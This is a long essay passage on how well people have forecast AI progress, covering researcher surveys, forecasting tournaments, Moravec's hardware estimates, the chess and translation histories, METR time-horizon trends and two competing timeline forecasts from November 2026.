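Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 with about 740 researchers. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, widened the invitation to six publication venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Another team put similar questions to researchers in late 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that they expected several milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. Grace also ran a survey in 2024. She said in July 2025 that its results would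 be out soon, in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander graded the first two surveys with the help of three judges. The 2016 forecasts in this table are the averages that Grace and colleagues published, and the last two columns are Alexander's.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Done, as judged in 2023 |
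|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its choice of moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
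| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | 2027 | 2022, doubtful |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Read a text aloud as well as a voice actor | 2025 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 | 2032 | Not yet |

The first seven tasks all arrived between one and four years sooner than the 2016 researchers forecast. Alexander nevertheless called their performance "just right", finding that they had placed six of the 32 milestones too early and six too late. One reason is that he used the median answer, which for the school essay was 2023, the year he judged that AI had managed it. The published average was 2026, and by that measure the same replies were three years too late.

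The 2022 survey did badly by any method. Nine of its milestones had arrived by the time Alexander wrote, all sooner than forecast, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. Some had been reached before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but Grace kept the poker question so that the two surveys would match, and in 2022 the researchers forecast that AI would reach this milestone in 2027. The question may have misled them, since people may assume that nobody would ask about something that has already happened. But ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was released three months after the survey ended, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

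Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a task of medium difficulty, regardless of when they were asked. If so, people who predicted 2022 when asked in 2016 would predict 2028 if asked again in 2022. He found that the typical predicted date moved three years later over those six years, about half the shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. The 2016 respondents may have seemed accurate because AI happened to reach the medium-difficulty tasks in about the number of years they would have given anyway.

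The researchers' forecasts changed only modestly after ChatGPT's release. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without human help. This was their longest forecast for any of the survey's 39 tasks. They expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by about 2040, ten years earlier.

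### How the wording moved the answers

Respondents who named a year for each probability consistently gave earlier dates than those who named a probability for each year. When asked in 2023 about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the group naming years put a 50 per cent chance at 17 years away, and the group naming probabilities put it at 34 years away. A similar gap appeared in 2016 for a much easier task, classifying images, where the two forms of the question gave 2020 and 2026. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

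Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. Most respondents estimated when machines could do "every task", but some estimated when machines could do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
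| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Grace and colleagues suggest this may have led respondents to give later dates. The occupations question also lacked an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems enough to justify a gap of about 70 years. Most respondents probably had no settled view and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind.

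### Who decides that a task is done?

The 2023 survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Alexander and his judges asked whether an AI had actually done it. The two tests can give different results for any task that no large laboratory has tried. Alexander marks the video game Angry Birds as unconquered in 2023, but that could mean that the game was hard for AI or that nobody with enough money had tried.

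StarCraft shows how much a milestone's exact wording matters. AI Impacts treats DeepMind's win in 2018 as the point when AI reached the top of the human range, but Alexander still counts the milestone as unmet five years later. The milestone requires a program to win at least half its games against the best players while seeing only what appears on the screen.

Whether a language milestone has been met is even more a matter of opinion. Alexander lists speech transcription as achieved in 2022 in one table and as unmet in another. The translation milestone requires a program to match a fluent amateur "for most types of text, and for most popular languages". Current models probably do so for news reports and business letters, which would make the 2016 forecast of 2024 a good one. A strict judge could still say they fall short because they mistranslate some idioms.

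More careful definitions would help, but they take a lot of work to write. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* reports at least five competing definitions of human-level AI. It also points out that businesses often automate by changing the job. A restaurant may redesign its menu and service to suit machines, and nobody can then say what share of the old work a machine does. One remedy is to ask forecasters several overlapping questions and combine the answers, but this takes more effort and bores them.

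### Forecasts with recorded probabilities

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these disputes by using questions with numerical answers. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and scores them. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether each true value fell in the upper or lower part of the range that forecasters had thought likely.

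Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and too much growth in the power of the world's leading supercomputers and in the number of papers on particular AI topics. Prieto doubts that these two measure AI progress well. The supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any half-year depends on conference deadlines.

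The tournament forecasts were only a little better than chance. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, even though the tournament offered prize money. A mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts had answered an earlier, smaller set of AI questions. Their forecasts averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions and showed no bias.

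The most famous miss came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised in mid-2021. He asked superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions, to predict AI scores on two difficult tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from American high-school maths competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gives the results.

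| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

Models improved nearly twice as much as forecast on MMLU and about seven times as much on MATH. The superforecasters had thought a MATH score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. They may have relied on the test's designers, who had found that larger models did only slightly better and wrote that substantial progress would need new algorithms. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the superforecasters. A year later he made new forecasts for July 2023 and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th is the middle.

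In a late-2022 tournament on existential risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters again underestimated progress on the two tests. According to Steinhardt, AI researchers did reasonably well. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this far too low and predicted a run costing over $1 billion by 2025.

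*Hurdles of using forecasting* suggests that good short-range forecasters may have learned to expect little change, because this scores well on most questions about the next few months, and that they may not notice when the habit stops working.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one edition of the test. New editions may be harder, so this doesn't settle the 2030 forecast, but the median expert clearly predicted too little progress.

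Wording caused trouble for the panel too. The experts estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description of AI progress as the closest match. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented the average estimates as if they were probabilities: a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. An expert who felt sure of moderate progress, but expected colleagues to disagree about how to describe it, might also have answered 23 per cent for "rapid". The institute corrected its report after critics complained.

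In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that it had repeated one of the panel's first questions, about a year after asking it. Repeating questions can show whether the panel's dates slide back each year, as Alexander found in Grace's surveys.

### Where progress was slower than forecast

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were too optimistic about several games and household tasks. They expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players within about three years, before it reached any other milestone on the list. Alexander's judges had still not seen this happen in 2023, and the researchers surveyed in 2022 had again put Angry Birds first. The 2016 group also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by about 2022. This had not happened by 2023 either, and the 2022 group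 had moved the date to 2027.

It is too early to score the 2016 forecast that machines would be able to drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, which is still a year away.

Some forecasters have overestimated AI's effect on public opinion. In a survey for 2025 by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted what share of Americans would name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2 per cent, but the actual figure was about 0.6 per cent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares this forecast and the survey's others with the results.

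| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
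| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters had unusually high expectations of AI. Half thought that machines would surpass people at every task by 2030. They overestimated progress on one of the five tests, SWE-Bench Verified, but their forecast of the companies' revenue was still only about half the actual figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, their usual assumption that revenue would double or triple would have produced a forecast of at most $19 billion.

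Forecasting scores on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified was easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 24 and 72 per cent around the time of the survey, and the organisers later added those figures to the questions.

### Does a clear score make a task easier to forecast?

Among the 2016 milestones, tasks with a clear score arrived later relative to their forecasts than tasks whose results people had to judge. Poker and sorting long lists of numbers arrived on time. StarCraft, Angry Birds and a set of Atari games that the program had to learn in 20 minutes were all overdue in 2023, and no game with a clear winner came early. Two tasks that people had to judge, giving good answers to open-ended questions and explaining its own moves in a game, were ones AI managed about four years early.

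Models also beat the forecasts for MMLU and MATH, which have answer keys, so generous judges who accepted the language tasks too soon could explain at most part of this pattern. The subject of the task seems to matter more than how people score it.

| | Clear score | Decided by opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Language, code and mathematics | MMLU, MATH and Cybench faster than forecast; SWE-Bench Verified slightly slower | Essays, open-ended answers and explanations faster |
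| Games and physical tasks | Angry Birds, StarCraft and Atari slower; Go faster than most people expected | Laundry slower |

Planned Obsolescence describes the same division in the 2016 survey, with language and programming ahead of schedule and games and robotics behind. Spending may explain part of this division. Companies spent heavily on language models after 2016, and DeepMind had spent heavily on Go, but nobody had a comparable reason to master Angry Birds.

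A clear score doesn't guarantee a good forecast at short range either. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts for all five tests were within a quarter of the true score, while the forecasts for revenue and public concern were wrong by factors of about two and three, although revenue and poll results are also clear numbers. Most of the tests had a maximum of 100 per cent, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate a high score, whereas revenue has no maximum.

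A score is more useful for forecasting when there are past results to extend. Levy had 18 years of chess ratings when he made his forecast in 1986, but the MATH test was about six months old when the superforecasters predicted scores on it in mid-2021.

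## What may a forecaster infer from these two histories?

Computers took decades longer to beat the chess champion and to handle idioms than the first forecasters expected, and today's AI forecasters draw different lessons from that. Some discount every confident date they hear. Some track the growth of computing power, and others extrapolate from whatever scores they can find. Others think neither milestone helps much in predicting when machines will match human ability in general. The record supports each of these lessons up to a point, but each would have misled a forecaster badly in some cases.

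### Should forecasters discount confident dates?

Several of the field's founders predicted major advances too early. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he picked 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines and science would advance explosively. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

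For his 2016 study, Muehlhauser checked the original sources of many such predictions and found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Simon's sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected these to include some rough manual work, some problem solving and services that need face-to-face contact, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. It is therefore unclear whether he was predicting a machine with all of a person's abilities.

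Minsky may never have made the most extreme prediction of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years, but he denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter had also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely manage straight corridors as fit to explore the moon. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view that such a machine would take four to four hundred years, though Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like this before 1977.

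A 1972 survey suggests that most researchers were less hopeful than the famous ones. Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50. By contrast, six public predictions made before 1980 all put it less than 30 years away, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Researchers who expected a long wait may have seen little reason to publish a date.

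After about 1973, experts became more cautious. Muehlhauser's collection includes only three published dates for human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. In 1984, senior researchers coined the term "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against promising too much. A forecaster who discounts predictions from experts who have already become more cautious may be correcting for the same error twice.

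The best-known statistical case for distrusting AI forecasts comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They reduced 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to a single date each. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date 16 to 25 years away is convenient for a forecaster because it is soon enough to seem important but too distant to be checked during the forecaster's career. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

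The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

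| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. The people trying to build general AI were among the most optimistic, either because they knew more or because optimists chose that work.

The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Suppose that in each of the years 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012, two of the 10-year predictions and one of the 20-year predictions have failed. The failures are mostly short predictions because most of the longer ones have not come due. AI Impacts points out that if the failed predictions resemble the whole set, recent forecasters must be giving different answers from earlier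 ones, which undermines the claim that they are repeating the same error.

Even after these corrections, people still gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead suspiciously often. This is a reason to treat any single date as very uncertain, but it doesn't show that the true date is later. Beating the chess champion took four times as long as Simon forecast. Applying the same factor to Levy's 1986 forecast that programs would reach champion level in 1994 moves the date to 2018, 21 years too late. Applying it to Hut's hundred years for Go gives 2397.

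Much smaller discounts can go wrong too. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. By November 2026 the group thought that AI's speed-up of research at one company was five months ahead of the scenario. In February a reader could reasonably have stretched out the scenario's dates, but by November that adjustment looked doubtful.

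A forecaster can also get the date wrong but still be right about what machines can eventually do. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial written after Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, Vardi suggests that Simon may have been right about machines doing any work a person can do, even though his timing was off.

### Does hardware set the date?

Simon and Newell could not have had their champion by 1967 because computers were too slow. Moravec, the roboticist who blamed AI's decades of slow progress on a shortage of computing power, used the same idea to forecast. He asked how powerful a computer would have to be to match a human brain, and when such a machine would be cheap.

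Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. He extrapolated the fall in computing prices and concluded that home computers would reach this level before 2030.

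Moravec's earlier forecasts were much less successful. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he estimated the brain's speed at 10^12 operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a computer to match it in about ten years. He had raised the estimate to 10^13 by the mid-1980s and to 10^14 by 1998, a hundredfold increase in about 25 years.

Moravec's 1998 forecast of computer speed was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at about $1,600, does roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is close to his figure if one operation counts as one instruction. But he expected memory to grow as fast as speed, and the card has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of what he thought a brain needed.

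Moravec also thought that chess confirmed his estimate of the brain's computing power. He credited Deep Blue with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for a human, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is very weak, because nobody knows how efficiently a brain plays chess, and much smaller fractions could seem plausible too. Hsu's lower estimate of the instructions needed for each position would put Deep Blue at about 400,000 MIPS, or 1/250 of the human figure. Stockfish 8 needed only 68 MIPS to play at Kasparov's level, or about 1/1,500,000 of the human figure.

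A forecaster could know the brain's computing power exactly and still not know when anyone will write the software. McCarthy argued for years that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. In 1977 he said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

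The history of chess partly supports McCarthy, since a 1976 computer might have beaten the champion with a program that nobody yet knew how to write. The history of language supports Moravec, because no 1970s computer could have trained anything like GPT-3.

Moravec's calculation also left out the computation needed to train a language model. The largest Llama 3.1 model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, or 8.1 × 10^11 in total. Moravec's brain-sized machine could therefore produce about 120 tokens a second, much faster than a person talks, if it had enough memory. But training the model took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would take the same machine over 11,000 years. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs for smaller machines to copy, and he imagined the large ones as perhaps 1,000 times as powerful. A computer that powerful would still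 need 11 years. In 1998 he could not have worked out how much computation training would take, because nobody knew the method.

Armstrong and Sotala make a general version of this objection. They distinguish "grind", which is progress that money and hard work can produce, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. An argument from faster computers to human-level AI is valid only if the forecaster has shown that the remaining work is grind. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If machines can find such ideas, some of what used to count as insight may also depend on computing power, which would make the hardware argument stronger than it was in 2012.

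Hardware also didn't determine the order in which machines gained abilities. Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape slowly flooding as computers improved, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Machines learned to hold a convincing conversation well before they could fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant. A forecaster who relied on his map would have expected them to master both at about the same time, but companies could train language models on existing text, and nobody had a comparable record of people doing manual work.

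### Extending today's trends

In chess, extending the trend in ratings gave the right decade, while experts' predictions ranged from the 1980s to never. Armstrong and Sotala would expect this because experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. In such cases a simple formula often beats the expert, even when it uses the expert's own criteria. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) reached a similar conclusion from several case studies.

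Forecasters now have more data series to extrapolate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale for comparing models over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, and a five-point gain would take about four months at 14 points a year.

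Results above a trend may be luck or the start of a steeper trend. Chess forecasters had difficulty telling which in the late 1970s, when programs began to improve faster. Anyone who extended the old trend predicted a date several years too late. Shannon warned in 1963 that people tend to extend progress in a straight line when it is exponential. He said they also miss sudden changes, so they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

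Another widely used series comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt them. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but was doubling about every 135 days in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or about 120 days.

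Small differences in such a rate and the choice of target both matter a great deal. The table shows how long it would take to get from an eight-hour horizon to each of three longer ones.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | At 210 days each | At 120 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
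| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 11.3 | 6.5 years | 3.7 years |

Two people who agree that progress is exponential could therefore disagree by five years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their earlier method for predicting when AI could replace a leading AI company's programmers. It was unclear which horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially.

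Chess programs and champions had ratings on the same scale, so forecasters knew what rating a program needed to match a champion. Nobody knows what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would show that a model is as useful as an office worker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

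The test must also stay relevant as models improve. Chess had the same rules in 1997 as in 1957, but AI testers have to keep adding harder tasks. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster can't predict when models will get better at such work by extrapolating from the coding tasks.

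A trend also lasts only as long as whatever drives it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for a decade, the quarterly additions would become about 9,500 times as large. Computing power in chess grew only about 25-fold in a typical decade, which is much easier to sustain. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow, and thought this would slow progress unless AI took over more of the research.

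Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The trend in chess ratings holds up well, because other programs would have passed the champion by about 2006 even without IBM, but the date of the match is much less robust because it depended on IBM. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about when machines will reach a level of ability than about when someone will prove it in public.

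### Did chess reveal anything about intelligence?

Many early researchers cared about chess because they expected it to explain thinking in general. In a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote that these researchers believed anyone who understood great chess playing "would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". If they had been right, a computer champion would have been a sign that human-level AI was close.

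The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that good players first sense which part of the position matters, instead of counting through the alternatives as programs did. He also thought that success on simple problems was no evidence that the same methods would work on hard ones. AI researchers mostly ignored or misrepresented the report. They enjoyed seeing him lose a chess game to Mac Hack in 1967, though his loss was not evidence against his argument. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the report he decided that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Some of those statements, taken literally, have turned out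 to be false.

McCarthy had hoped that chess would teach researchers about intelligence, and the way the machines won disappointed him. His book review *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* a few weeks after the match, recalls the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists had learned a great deal from breeding that fruit fly because it was simple and quick to study. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, in which case "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

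McCarthy listed three human methods that chess programmers had dropped or never developed because raw speed worked better. People consider only a few promising moves. They reject a move that resembles one they have already found to be bad, while programs rejected the same moves millions of times. They also divide the board into areas, study each one separately, and then consider how they affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as the normal game, but programs like Deep Blue could not search it deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

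McCarthy was right that Deep Blue's methods would not carry over to Go, where he considered dividing the board into separate areas "absolutely necessary". But AlphaGo's programmers trained neural networks on a very large number of positions instead of writing a procedure for this, and the networks learned whatever was needed about separate areas. More computing power therefore did solve the harder problem, once it was used for learning instead of search.

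Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was almost no evidence about other abilities. The argument for treating language as a sign of general ability is stronger. Bar-Hillel thought machines could not translate well without knowing a lot about the world, and people use language to discuss nearly everything they do. A model trained to predict text has to learn something about medicine, law and programming, and can then translate, write code and answer questions. Progress in one of these tasks has often come with progress in the others.

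That argument has already failed in a narrower form, since programs solved the Winograd schemas without showing much common sense elsewhere. Models that can explain thousands of idioms still misread some literal uses. Mastery of language is better evidence of broad ability than mastery of chess, but it is not evidence of equal ability at everything. Forecasters can also test a language model on whatever task interests them, which they could not do with Deep Blue, so they have less need to guess from a single milestone.

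### Two forecasts from November 2026

On 10 November 2026 two groups published views of AI's future that rely on different parts of this record. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The project's members now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic member, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The members also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

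The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of this much acceleration by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the date.

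| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

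These are trend extrapolations, like Levy's, but they rest on much less evidence. Levy had 18 years of results from games that anyone could check. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. The dates in the table agree fairly well, but several of the methods depend on information about one company, so an error in that information could affect all of those methods. The group has also changed its forecasts quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

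However, new evidence should change a forecast. Hyatt forecast badly in 1993 because he gave more weight to the visible weaknesses of chess programs than to how fast they were improving. Someone who dismisses the METR estimate because current models make poor research decisions could be repeating his mistake.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a contrasting view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate its own development, but they see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out research and write it up, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. METR (2026) found something similar when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model. The model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable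 results, but METR thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

Both groups can be right about the present, since AI may speed up a laboratory considerably by writing code and running experiments while people still choose what to study. They disagree about how long it will be before AI can make that choice too. A company cannot fully replace people until AI can do every essential task. The last task can take decades longer than the others, as it did with translation programs, which handled plain prose long before they handled idioms. But the method that finally handled idioms was a general one that nobody had aimed at them in particular, and the same could happen with research judgement.

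The groups also disagree about what happens afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials still take years. The histories of chess and idiom can't settle this disagreement, because both milestones were about what machines could do, not how quickly people changed their work as a result.

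Forecasters will not have to wait long to compare the two views on research. If Lifland and colleagues are right, expert reviewers should soon begin to accept papers that AI produced without human direction. If reviewers still reject such papers at the end of 2027 while scores on coding tests keep rising, Kapoor and colleagues will have the better case.

### Can two famous cases support a rule?

People remember the chess prediction because it failed so badly and because the match was a worldwide event. Computers also overtook the best humans at draughts in the 1990s, but Moravec remarks that the game was not very glamorous and few people noticed. A list of famous milestones leaves out most of the tasks that machines mastered without much public attention, and most of the forecasts that were roughly right.

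Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that nearly all arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few examples, with people who think it is possible listing forecasts that came true and people who think it is hopeless listing ones that failed. He looked for a fair study of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and did not find one. Most old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. Few studies could compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending the previous trend, so it was usually unclear whether a correct forecast had been difficult.

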